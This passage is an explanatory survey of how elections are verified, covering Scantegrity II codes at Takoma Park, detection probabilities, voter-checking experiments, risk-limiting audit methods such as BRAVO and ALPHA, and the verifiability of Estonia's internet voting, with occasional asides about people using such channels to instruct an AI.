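In Scantegrity II, voters mark their ballots without a computer. The voter fills in an oval on a paper ballot with a special pen, which makes a three-digit code appear inside the oval. The codes are random and differ from ballot to ballot, so a code doesn't reveal the vote. She can copy down the code and the ballot's number before scanning the ballot, then look up the number on the election website later. If the software recorded a different candidate, the website will show a different code.

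A voter can see that she marked the right oval, but she can't see whether the system links its code to the right candidate. To test the printing, auditors pick unused ballots at random, reveal every code on them, and compare the codes with records that officials publish after the election. Officials commit to those records beforehand, so they can't alter the records to match the ballots. Voters' secrecy depends on the trustees, because enough of them acting together could work out which code belongs to which candidate.

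Takoma Park, Maryland, used the system to elect its mayor and council on 3 November 2009. Carback, Chaum and colleagues (2010), in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*, call this the first binding government election to combine end-to-end verifiability with ballot secrecy. An outside auditor, Lillie Coney, revealed the codes on about 50 ballots, and all matched the records. Of the 1,728 people who voted, about 66, or almost 4%, looked up their codes before the deadline for complaints. Absentee voters had no way to check, since officials decided not to post special pens to so few people. Quite a few voters at the polling place didn't realise they could check, or that they had to write down the codes. Some said they hadn't read the instructions because they already knew how to vote.

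### How many altered ballots would get through

Checks by 4% of voters, or even 1%, can be enough. Suppose a device alters $k$ ballots and people challenge a share $a$ of all ballots at random. Each altered ballot escapes with probability $1 - a$. If the challenges are independent of one another, all $k$ escape with probability $(1 - a)^k$, so the chance of catching the device at least once is

$$1 - (1 - a)^k.$$

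If people challenge 1% of ballots and the device alters 300, the chance that none of the 300 is challenged is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the chance of catching the device is about 95%.

The number of voters determines how many ballots an attacker must alter, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. To overturn a 1% lead among a million voters, an attacker must alter about 5,000 ballots, and challenges to 1% of ballots would almost certainly expose the attack. In a society with 2,000 voting members, about 10 alterations erase a 1% lead, and the same rate of challenges has only about a 10% chance of catching any of them.

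Carback and colleagues conclude that the 66 checks in Takoma Park would very probably have exposed any fraud large enough to change the outcome. This is clearly right for the mayor's race. The winner led by 336 votes, and the formula gives a better than 99% chance of catching the 168 alterations needed for a tie. The evidence is weaker for the Ward 6 council seat, which was won by 77 votes. Altering 39 votes would have changed that result, and the chance of catching this was about 78% if the people who checked were spread evenly across the city. Officials also counted all the paper ballots by hand, so Takoma Park did not have to rely on these odds.

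A check exposes nothing unless the voter notices the mismatch and reports it. Hilt and colleagues list checking, noticing and reporting as the three assumptions behind every method of this kind. In practice, then, $a$ is the share of voters who check, times the share of those who notice an error, times the share of those who report it. For 300 altered ballots, the chance of at least one report falls quickly:

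| What voters do | Effective share | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% check, and all of them notice and report | 1% | 95% |
| 1% check, but only half of them notice | 0.5% | 78% |
| 1% check, half notice, and half of those report | 0.25% | 53% |
| 0.1% check, and all of them notice and report | 0.1% | 26% |
| The device alters only ballots of people who never check | 0 | 0 |

The last row applies no matter how many other people check. A polling-place machine has little information about the person using it, whereas a phone holds years of data on its owner's habits. If people sent their instructions to an AI from their own phones, malware could often tell who never checks. Random tests by auditors would not help, because the malware could behave correctly on the auditors' phones.

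### What people do when they can check

The first difficulty is getting people to complete the process. In *From Error to Error*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2015) analysed an experiment they had first reported in 2014. Thirty-seven eligible US voters tried to cast a ballot and then verify it with each of Helios, Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter. In Prêt à Voter, voters mark a paper ballot and then tear off and destroy the list of candidates. Participants failed to cast a ballot 42% of the time and failed to verify one 53% of the time.

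With Helios, 12 of the 37 people encrypted their ballot but never logged in to cast it, probably because the screen showed that the system had received something. With the two paper systems, the most common failure was forgetting to scan the ballot. Only one person correctly copied down the Scantegrity codes for all 27 contests on the ballot.

These failure rates probably exaggerate the problem for polling places. The experimenters deliberately gave no help, whereas a poll worker would have pointed to the scanner, and most voters in Takoma Park who filled in a survey found the same system easy to use. The results are more worrying for people who vote alone at home. Acemyan and colleagues think better design could probably remove these errors, which has some support because a later system, STAR-Vote, was easier to use than all three.

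Checking a printed ballot is much simpler, yet most people don't do it. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment behind the 7% figure that Appel and Stark use. The researchers set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that they were testing the usability of a new voting machine. The machines changed one of the 13 contests on every printout. Of the 91 people who received no prompting, 40% looked at their ballot for at least two seconds and 6.6% told a poll worker about an error. Real voters seem no more careful. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes researchers' observations at a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their printout and the others looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, although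 the ballot had 18 contests.

The usual reply is that people can check well enough if someone prompts them. In the library experiment by Bernhard and colleagues, neither a sign above the scanner nor a reminder before voting made a measurable difference. When a poll worker spoke to people after their ballot had printed, the reporting rate rose to 14%. The rate was highest, at 86%, among the 21 people who were given a list of candidates to vote for and then asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection.

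Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, likewise conclude that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. In a further experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum's team required participants to compare their printout with the list they had voted from. The participants made four errors in 1,440 contests.

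This is evidence that people can check their printouts. It doesn't show that real voters would check at anything like these rates, because they choose their own candidates and few bring a written list. Even so, officials should encourage voters to fill in a sample ballot at home, and should ask them about the printout while they are holding it.

Voters who notice an error may also misunderstand its cause. Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 Estonians who had voted online, only two of whom had ever tried to verify a vote. None suggested that their own computer might change the vote, which is the main danger the phone check is meant to detect. When asked what they would think if the phone showed the wrong candidate, eight suspected a technical fault, eight doubted themselves (some gave both answers), and only two suspected tampering with the system. The sample was small and came partly from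 the researchers' own contacts and students, so the proportions mean little. But people who blame themselves for a mismatch have little reason to report it.

In *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 American election experts about using such systems in polling places. Six of the nine cybersecurity experts questioned how effective or practical the technology would be, and a number of participants doubted that enough voters would take the extra steps. Some argued that it addresses the wrong worry, since most Americans already believe that their own vote is counted correctly and are more suspicious of other people's. These are opinions, and the researchers did not interview voters or serving election officials. In the small American trials, however, voters in exit interviews generally liked the systems,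 and a fair number later looked up their ballots.

### A faulty device, a mistaken voter or a liar

By the formula, even the 6.6% reporting rate found without prompting would be enough, since about 20 voters would complain if machines misprinted 300 ballots. But as with Appel and Stark's one voter in 285, officials can't tell a true complaint from a mistake or a lie. Voters can't always tell either. In the library experiment, where every ballot contained an error, five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey thought it might have been their own fault.

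Officials will expect some mistaken complaints in any election, and may wait for several before they act. Waiting makes them much less likely to detect tampering. If 1% of voters check and a device alters 300 ballots, the chance of at least one report is 95%, but the chance of at least five is only about 18%. The complaints may also be spread thinly across polling places. Bernhard and colleagues consider a contest with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters correct 20% of the misprinted ballots, an attacker who alters just enough votes to win causes an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place. If voters correct 80%, the average is 20, which might prompt an investigation. Without an investigation, a later audit would compare the result with the misprinted paper and confirm the wrong winner.

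Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, replies that officials can audit the machines themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Stark (2019), in *There is no Reliable Way to Detect Hacked Ballot-Marking Devices*, considers tests before the election nearly useless, partly because a hacked machine can check the date and work correctly until polling day. The disagreement depends on whether a machine can distinguish a test from a real voter. Tests on election day by people who act like ordinary voters are much harder to recognise. They also avoid the credibility problem if several witnesses agree in advance on what the tester will press.

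The same precaution strengthens the Benaloh challenge, which can't always prove to others that a device cheated. If the numbers that a device prints don't match the encrypted ballot, anyone can redo the calculation, and a signed receipt shows which device was at fault. But if a voter presses B and the device encrypts A, then prints A when challenged, the calculation is still correct, and a stranger has only her word for what she pressed. Two observers from rival parties who carry out the challenge together are far more convincing than one voter alone.

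Receipts for cast ballots are better evidence, though of a different fault. If a ballot the device signed never appears on the bulletin board, the voter can show the signed receipt to anyone. Benaloh calls this evidence of wrongdoing by poll workers but not proof, because the voter might have left without handing in her card.

A voter who gets a wrong return code can hardly prove it, since she could have faked a picture of her screen. But some systems count a ballot only after the voter enters a confirmation code from her sheet, so she can withhold that code and vote on paper instead. A second device gives her a similar option if the rules let her vote again. Either option protects her vote even if officials dismiss her report, but it doesn't protect people who didn't check.

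Ali and Murray use the term *accountability* for a voter's ability to prove that a check failed without revealing her vote. Scantegrity II comes closest to providing this. A voter who complains has to supply the code that appeared when she marked her ballot. If that code belongs to a different oval from the one on record, she has good evidence for her complaint, because the code was invisible until someone marked that oval. If the code isn't on her ballot at all, she is mistaken or lying. The designers intended a liar to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a code, but a programming error, which they discovered after printing had begun, raised this to about 1 in 360.

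Takoma Park received only one complaint about codes. A voter had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8, and he remarked that a less trusting person would take this as proof of an altered vote. After the deadline, officials revealed the codes on every ballot cast, and two independent auditors confirmed that they matched the commitments made before the election. Carback and colleagues concluded that the voter had almost certainly misread the digit. Because of the commitments, officials could support that explanation with evidence instead of only telling him he was wrong.

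One expert interviewed by Haney and colleagues feared that even a small discrepancy could make a basically sound election look completely compromised. Several experts recommended keeping paper ballots to settle such cases. A channel for instructing an AI would face the same disputes, probably with more at stake. People who disliked an instruction could organise thousands of false complaints. An operator who had tampered with an instruction could also dismiss thousands of genuine complaints as an organised campaign. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the complaints came with evidence. Scantegrity's evidence depends on secret codes printed on paper, and the voter's recourse with return codes depends on a sheet that arrives by post. Either would be hard to supply to billions of people who gave instructions frequently.

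## Risk-limiting audits: testing an outcome by sampling paper ballots

Takoma Park could count all its paper ballots by hand because only 1,728 people had voted. California had 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory in the state by examining about 97 ballots drawn at random, without having to trust the voting machines. The sample could be this small partly because Obama led by more than 20 points.

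### What the risk limit promises

Auditors begin by supposing that the reported winner may have lost, and keep drawing ballots until the sample gives strong evidence against this. If they end up counting every ballot by hand and find a different winner, that count replaces the reported result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong reported outcome. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether a programming error, a broken scanner or a hacker caused it. The audit can't change a correct outcome, because only a full hand count can replace the reported result.

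Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the method in 2008. Older audits give no such guarantee. California's law required each county to count the votes in 1% of its precincts, however close the race was. Some officials say these audits check whether the machines are working correctly. Appel and Stark reply that machines never work perfectly, and that what matters is whether they worked well enough to find the real winner.

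A 5% risk limit means that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming it. It does not mean that a confirmed outcome has a 5% chance of being wrong, a misreading that Lindeman and Stark warn against and that appears in the documentation of *rlauxe*, an open-source auditing program. The chance that a confirmed outcome is wrong also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong. Suppose officials audit 1,000 elections with a 5% limit. If 10 have the wrong winner, an average of at most 0.5 wrong outcomes will be confirmed along with all 990 right ones, so no more than about one confirmed outcome in 2,000 is wrong. If 900 have the wrong winner, up to 45 wrong outcomes could be confirmed along with the 100 right ones, and almost a third of the confirmed outcomes could be wrong.

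The audit tests the outcome, meaning who won, so passing it doesn't certify the vote totals. If the machines report 60% for a candidate who really received 57%, the audit should confirm her victory even though the reported share is wrong.

### A running score

The simplest procedure is *ballot polling*, in which auditors read randomly drawn ballots and ignore everything the machines reported except the result. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, gave the standard version. In a race between two candidates, let $s$ be the winner's reported share of the vote and $\alpha$ the risk limit:

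1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, read it and put it back.
3. If it is a vote for the reported winner, multiply the score by $2s$. If it is a vote for the loser, multiply the score by $2(1-s)$. If it has no valid vote, leave the score alone.
4. If the score has reached $1/\alpha$, stop and confirm the outcome. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up and count them all.

If the reported share is 60% and the risk limit is 5%, each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, and the audit stops at 20. Seventeen votes in a row for the winner would be enough. A more typical sample of 150 ballots, with 90 for the winner and 60 for the loser, gives

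$$1.2^{90} \cdot 0.8^{60} \approx 20.5,$$

and the audit can stop. If the same 150 ballots had split evenly, the score would be about 0.05 and the auditors would have to carry on. The score measures how many times more probable the sample is if the reported share is right than if the race was a tie.

A wrong outcome rarely passes the audit. The hardest one to detect is a tie, in which each valid ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so the score stays the same on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game, stopping if she reaches $20. However long she plays, she has $1 on average. Since she can never have less than nothing, a chance above 1 in 20 of reaching $20 would raise her average above $1. Her chance is therefore at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the game is unfavourable and the chance is even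 smaller.

This argument is an informal version of a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville, which *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) uses to prove the guarantee. The guarantee holds even though the auditors check the score after every ballot and stop as soon as it is favourable. Doing the same in an ordinary opinion poll would invalidate the stated margin of error.

### How many ballots?

If the reported share is accurate, the average number of valid ballots that auditors need is approximately

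$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{s\ln(2s) + (1-s)\ln(2(1-s))}.$$

For a 5% risk limit, this gives about 150 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote, 600 at 55% and 15,000 at 51%. The number is roughly $6/m^2$, where $m$ is the winner's lead as a fraction of the vote, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of ballots. It also depends on which ballots happen to be drawn, so some audits will need far more than the average.

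Lindeman and Stark's figures are for a 10% risk limit, which requires less evidence. They expect to sample 120 ballots when the reported share is 60% and 480 when it is 55%, in line with the formula. At 52% they expect 3,860, whereas the formula gives about 2,900. Their figure is higher because their version tests a share one point below the reported one, so that a small error in the reported share is less likely to force a full hand count.

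The formula doesn't include the number of voters. A randomly drawn ballot is as informative in a state of ten million voters as in a town of ten thousand. Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008. If people instructed an AI by paper ballot, auditors could check a worldwide vote with no more ballots than a national one with the same margin, but they would need a reliable list of where every ballot in the world was stored.

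In practice, auditors draw a few hundred ballots at once rather than calculating after each one, which makes the method less efficient. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rounds of 20 ballots. The score passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but falls back by the end of the second round, so auditors who calculate it only at the end of each round don't stop until the 80th ballot. The paper presents stopping rules that take the rounds into account. For the state margins in the 2016 presidential election, a first round with a 90% chance of finishing the audit needs about half as many ballots under these rules as it does when auditors simply calculate the score at the end of the round.

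BRAVO also performs poorly when the reported shares are inaccurate. Suppose the machines report 60% for a candidate who actually received 54%. She won by eight points, but with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 she needs about 55% of the sampled votes to keep the score from shrinking. The audit will probably end in a full hand count that confirms her victory. ALPHA avoids this by replacing the reported share with an estimate that the auditors update from the ballots they have already read. Because they set the estimate before drawing each ballot, the game stays fair and Ville's theorem still applies. In some of Stark's examples, ALPHA needs a sample 100,000 times smaller than BRAVO's. It also lets auditors draw ballots without putting them back, which saves work in small elections.

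### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

Auditors can examine far fewer ballots if the voting system exports a record of how it read each one. In a *ballot-comparison audit*, they first check that these records add up to the reported result. They then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

Suppose the records show a 10-point lead for a candidate who actually tied or lost. The records must then overstate her lead by at least 10 votes for every 100 ballots. The worst error on a single ballot is to record a vote for her opponent as a vote for her, which overstates her lead by two votes. So at least 5 records in every 100 must be wrong. The chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots would all match their records is then at most $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. For a 2-point lead, at least 1 record in 100 must be wrong, and 299 matching ballots are enough to bring that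 chance below 5%. The same calculation applies to voters who challenge their devices, except that here auditors choose the ballots and don't depend on voters' diligence.

Actual rules require slightly more ballots, so that a stray error won't automatically lead to a full hand count. These rules all use the *diluted margin* $m$, which is the lead divided by the number of ballots cast, including blank ones. Appel and Stark give a rule of thumb of $7/m$ for a 5% risk limit, or 70 ballots for a 10-point lead and 350 for a 2-point lead. An example in Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023) needs about 125 ballots for a 5-point lead, which would correspond to about 62 for 10 points and 312 for 2. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit gives 48 ballots for a 10-point lead and 240 for a 2-point lead.

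| Winner's lead | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison, if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 35 |
| 10 points | 600 | 70 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 350 |

The table shows approximate samples for a 5% risk limit, with the rule of thumb for comparison.

Auditors must check more ballots when they find errors in the sample, and how many more depends on how suspicious the errors are. With a diluted margin of 5% and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's auditors can stop after 96 ballots if they find no errors. They need 124 if the machine once counted an invalid ballot as a vote for the winner, since faint or messy marks cause a few errors like this in any election. They need 236 if it once gave the winner a vote that belonged to her opponent, because a working machine should almost never do that.

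Merced, California, used a comparison audit in November 2011 to check its races for mayor and city council. Voters had cast 7,120 ballots, and the leading candidate for mayor was 194 votes ahead. The city's voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so the county rescanned them all and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret the images. His totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winners. The auditors posted his records online so that anyone could check that they didn't change, then compared 198 randomly chosen ballots with them. All 198 matched, which confirmed Wang's winners, and therefore the official ones, at a 10% risk limit.

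### When only some ballots have records

Many voting systems can link records to mail ballots but not to ballots from polling places. Stark's ONEAudit uses invented records for the polling-place ballots. This works because the audit tests only the total overstatement of the winner's lead.

If a vote for Alice counts as +1 and a vote for Bob as −1, a precinct that reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob has an average of 0.8. The auditors pretend that the machine recorded every ballot in the precinct as 0.8 of a vote for Alice. This record understates her lead by 0.2 when they draw a vote for Alice and overstates it by 1.8 when they draw a vote for Bob. If the precinct's count was right, the 900 understatements and 100 overstatements cancel, because each group totals 180. If the count exaggerated Alice's lead, the invented records together exaggerate it by the same amount.

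In one of Stark's examples, voters cast 20,000 ballots and the diluted margin is 5%. Half the ballots were cast by mail and have linked records, while the rest were cast in ten precincts and have none. With a 5% risk limit, ballot polling takes about 2,300 ballots. Counting whole precincts, along with some individual mail ballots, takes about 7,250. If half the precincts went 900 to 100 for Alice and half went 900 to 100 for Bob, ONEAudit takes about 800. If those splits were 990 to 10 instead, it takes about 170, because the invented records are almost always close to the truth.

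### Turning other voting rules into averages

Not every election is decided by which candidate gets the most votes. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) shows how to reduce many voting rules to one statistical problem. Stark's framework, SHANGRLA, assigns a number to every ballot so that the reported outcome is right if the average is above one half.

To check whether Alice beat Bob, auditors assign 1 to each vote for Alice, 0 to each vote for Bob and ½ to any other ballot. If ten ballots include five for Alice, four for Bob and one blank, the average is 0.55, which is above ½, so Alice won. If Alice needs two thirds of the valid votes to win, each vote for her is worth ¾ instead, so that the average is exactly ½ when she has exactly two thirds.

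Larger contests need several averages. If voters elect three people from seven candidates, each of the three winners must have beaten each of the four losers, which gives twelve claims to test. The auditors can test all twelve on the same sample, each at the 5% level. Although testing many claims usually increases the chance of a false result, the chance of confirming a wrong outcome stays at or below 5% because the audit requires every claim to pass. If the outcome is wrong, at least one claim is false, and that claim has at most a 5% chance of passing.

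The same method covers voting rules that award points. For instant-runoff elections, it uses claims such as "more voters ranked A first than mentioned B at all", which, if true, means that B can't have beaten A. A set of such claims can be enough to prove that the reported winner won, although the winner may have won even if some of the claims are false. San Francisco tried this in a pilot audit in November 2019. ALPHA fits the framework because it can test the average of any numbers within known limits, not only a share of votes.

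Researchers are still extending audits to harder cases. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026), for example, addresses elections that fill several seats from ranked ballots. A local race also requires a large sample if it appears on only one ballot in fifty and officials don't know which ones, because about 49 of every 50 ballots drawn won't include it.

### What the sample depends on

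An audit can find the right winner only if a full count of the paper would. If somebody removed a box of ballots before the audit, a perfect sample from the remaining boxes could confirm the wrong outcome. If somebody swapped ballots after a correct machine count, the audit could replace the right winner with the wrong one. Lindeman and Stark say that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact.

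Officials provide that evidence through a *compliance audit*. Appel and Stark want them to check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the number of voted, spoiled and unused ballots that came back, and that no polling place returned more ballots than voters signed for. Officials should also review how they accepted mail ballots, compare the numbers on security seals with the records, and watch the surveillance video from the storage room. At least two people should accompany ballots whenever they are not locked away or under surveillance.

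Counts of paper for the compliance audit should not come from the voting system, because the system would then be checking itself. Neither should the *ballot manifest*, a list of how many ballots each box contains, which auditors use to find the ballots they have drawn. If the manifest lists three boxes with 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot number 254 is the 24th in the second box. If the manifest omits a box, the ballots in that box can't be drawn. Preparing a manifest takes work, and *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explores audits that don't need a complete one.

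Officials must publish the tallies before anyone draws the sample, and the draw must be random and public. If hackers knew in advance which precincts auditors would visit, they could program their software to count correctly there. According to Appel and Stark, officials in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, once altered the tallies of precincts they already knew would be recounted, to make sure the recount would find no discrepancies.

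Auditors usually choose ballots by rolling dice in public and feeding the result into a published program that produces a long list of ballot numbers. Anyone who knows the result and the program can produce the same list. In Merced, each of the four people present contributed two digits, so a single honest participant could have spoiled an attempt to rig the draw. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020), a guide by an American advocacy group, says observers must be able to see every ballot the auditors read. It says observers may find it hard to tell whether auditors pulled the right ballot from a box of hundreds, and suggests printing serial numbers on ballots to help.

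Finally, the audit needs legal power to replace a wrong result. If officials have certified the winner and the law doesn't let them reverse that decision, an audit can reveal a wrong outcome but can't correct it, so it has no risk limit. Appel and Stark also want the law to set the risk limit, because an official who chooses it after seeing the result may have a conflict of interest.

### Auditing ballots that a machine marked

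The most serious dispute about these audits concerns ballots printed by ballot-marking devices. Few voters check these printouts, and even a full hand count can't correct a misprint that the voter missed. Stark therefore argues that auditing such ballots can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome, unless one redefines the "correct outcome" as whatever the paper shows.

His position has become stricter. In 2012 he and Lindeman treated a printout as an acceptable, though inferior, record if voters had an opportunity to inspect it, and noted that voters might not bother. Later experiments give good reason for the change, because hardly any voters inspected the printout, and the opportunity alone doesn't make it accurate.

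Voters' checks and election-day testing, the usual defences of the machines, don't restore the guarantee. The few voters who spot a misprint can't prove it, and testing has its own chance of failure, which the risk limit doesn't include.

An audit of machine-marked ballots is still worth doing because it can show that the scanners didn't miscount the printouts by enough to change the winner. That would rule out one important way to steal an election, but officials should claim no more than that. The problem is smaller where only voters who can't mark a paper ballot by hand use the devices. If these voters cast 2% of the ballots, a hacker who switched all their votes could change the winner's lead by at most 4 percentage points, so wider leads would be safe from this attack.

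### American practice

When Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012, no American state required risk-limiting audits. By 2020, Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia did. Sixteen states now use them, according to the Texas Secretary of State's office (cited in Radcliffe 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). All 50 states and Washington, D.C. conduct some kind of post-election audit, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, but most of these don't carry the guarantee of a risk-limiting audit.

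Colorado ran the first regular statewide audits, starting in 2017. Appel and Stark recommend its public dice-rolling ceremony as a model, and report that some local officials there find the new audits easier than the less informative ones they replaced. An auditor needs about two minutes to find a ballot and copy down its votes in two or three contests. Colorado's counties don't all have the same equipment, and *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) explains how to combine separate samples from different groups of ballots. Colorado's Secretary of State announced that the audit of the November 2026 midterms had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

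Georgia's record is more disputed. In 2020 the state chose to audit its presidential race, which Joe Biden had won by about a quarter of a percentage point. By the shortcut $6/m^2$, ballot polling with a 5% risk limit would have needed almost a million ballots. Officials instead counted all of the roughly five million by hand. They found several thousand ballots that some counties had left out of the original count, but Biden still won. A full hand count has a risk limit of zero if the paper is trustworthy. But Stark's objection applies here because Georgia's polling places used ballot-marking devices.

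Georgia audited its 2022 race for Secretary of State by counting more than 231,000 ballots in whole batches. Stark estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,400 ballots, and simple ballot polling about 700. The state described its count as a risk-limiting audit with a 5% risk limit, but Stark says it wasn't one, "for a variety of reasons".

In November 2026, Georgia audited 20 contests and counted more than a million ballots by hand. State officials announced a 99.98% match, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The match rate describes how accurately the machines counted. It is not a risk limit, which depends on the margin of each race and on how the auditors drew the sample.

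### Do audits make people trust the result?

The MIT Election Lab says audits can instill trust in close elections, and Lindeman and Stark expect simple calculations to increase public confidence. Both claims are plausible, but they are expectations rather than measurements. A good audit justifies confidence in the result, but public trust also depends on whether people hear about the audit, understand it and believe the people who ran it.

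Texas launched its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. It included the US Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin selecting ballots. Radcliffe quotes two critics who rejected the idea. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit." The former television correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" and said that Republicans should demand a count of all the paper ballots.

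They are mistaken about the statistics. For a lead of that size and a 5% risk limit, ballot polling needs only about 400 ballots, and the dice keep anyone from predicting which ones will be drawn. But some of their other demands are reasonable. Oltmann wanted officials to publish every chain-of-custody record, and Appel and Stark also want officials to make this kind of evidence public. Logan wanted checks on whether the people who voted were eligible, which a sample of anonymous ballots cannot show.

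A full hand count is easier to understand than a sample of 400 ballots, but it may not be any more likely to satisfy such critics. In Georgia in 2020, officials read every ballot by hand and found the same winner, but Donald Trump and many of his supporters went on saying that he had won the state.

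## Estonia: a check for the individual voter

Auditors can't run a risk-limiting audit on internet votes, because there is no paper to sample. Estonia introduced internet voting in 2005 and is the only country to offer it to all its voters, according to ODIHR's *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025), a review by the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026) reports that 312,181 people voted online in the parliamentary election of March 2023, or 51.2% of those who took part. Instead of a paper record, Estonia gives each voter a way to check her own vote and leaves most other checks to an appointed auditor.

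### From the identity card to the count

An Estonian internet vote works like a postal vote in two envelopes. The inner envelope is encryption, which hides the voter's choice, and the outer one is a digital signature, which shows who sent the vote.

1. The voter downloads the voting application to her computer and identifies herself with her national electronic identity, which she may have on a chip card or on her phone.
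2. The application shows the candidates in her district and encrypts her choice with the election's public key. She signs the encrypted vote by entering a PIN.
3. The application sends the signed vote to a collection server. A separate registration service confirms it, which makes it harder for the server to lose votes unnoticed.
4. The computer displays a QR code, which the voter can scan to check her vote on her phone. She had 30 minutes to do this in 2023. For the election of March 2027 she will have 15 minutes and at most three attempts.

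The time limit makes it harder for a coercer to use the check as proof. But Estonia's main defence against coercion is repeat voting. People can vote online as often as they like from the Monday to the Saturday before election day, and only the last vote counts. A paper ballot cancels any online vote.

After voting ends, officials process the votes offline with IVXV, the system Estonia has used since the 2017 local elections. *Testing for Trust* (Treier, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, divides the processing into five steps. Suppose a woman votes online for A on Monday while her employer watches, votes online for B at home on Wednesday, and votes on paper on Sunday. *Check* verifies the signatures on both online votes and compares them with the registration service's records. *Squash* cancels Monday's vote because she voted online again, and *revoke* cancels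 Wednesday's because she voted on paper. *Anonymise* removes the signatures from everyone's remaining votes, and *mix* shuffles them and produces a proof that the shuffle was done correctly.

Officials can then decrypt the votes with a private key. Before the election, they split this key into nine parts, which members of the State Electoral Office and the National Electoral Committee hold, according to ERR's *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting*. Officials count the online votes on Sunday evening and again on Monday.

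### Who can check what

| Property | The voter | The appointed auditor | The general public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | Yes, by phone, for a few minutes | No | No |
| Recorded as cast | Partly: the phone shows that the vote reached the server, but not that it stays there | Yes, by comparing the votes with the registration records | No |
| Tallied as recorded | No | Yes, from the processing files and proofs | No, though observers can watch the count |
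| Eligibility | No | Yes, from the signatures, if the official voter list is right | No |

Estonia has no public bulletin board of votes. The signed votes carry people's names, so publishing them would reveal who had voted and who had changed a vote. After the period for checking a vote by phone ends, the voter relies on the auditor for everything else.

Jaan Oruaas and Hillar Põldmaa of the firm FocusIT audited the electronic voting in the 2024 European election. *Euroopa parlamendi elektroonilise hääletuse toimingute audit* (Oruaas and Põldmaa, 2024) describes how they watched officials create the keys, rehearse the count and close the electronic ballot box. FocusIT was under contract to the State Electoral Office, whose work it was auditing. The auditors may have done the job well, but a losing party has less reason to accept the word of an auditor suspected of serving the organisers.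 ODIHR recommends that the law require independent bodies to carry out such controls and that it specify who may check the count.

The State Electoral Office maintains that internet voting is verifiable from start to finish. It isn't end-to-end verifiable in the sense used here, because members of the public can't check the count. Treier recounts that the system's designers, Heiberg and colleagues, first presented IVXV as end-to-end verifiable, but that later work from the same line of research argued that it balances verifiability against secrecy and protection from coercion, and doesn't meet the strongest definitions. ODIHR is more favourable, and considers that Estonia has mostly met ODIHR's earlier recommendations on verifiability.

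### Attacks that the phone check can miss

Voters checked 5.5% of internet votes in 2023, Hilt and colleagues report, although 68% of online voters in a survey knew they could. Even this low rate would be enough to expose malware that altered many votes at random, as long as some of the victims complained. Malware that makes the phone show the voter's chosen candidate is a harder problem, because more checks wouldn't reveal it.

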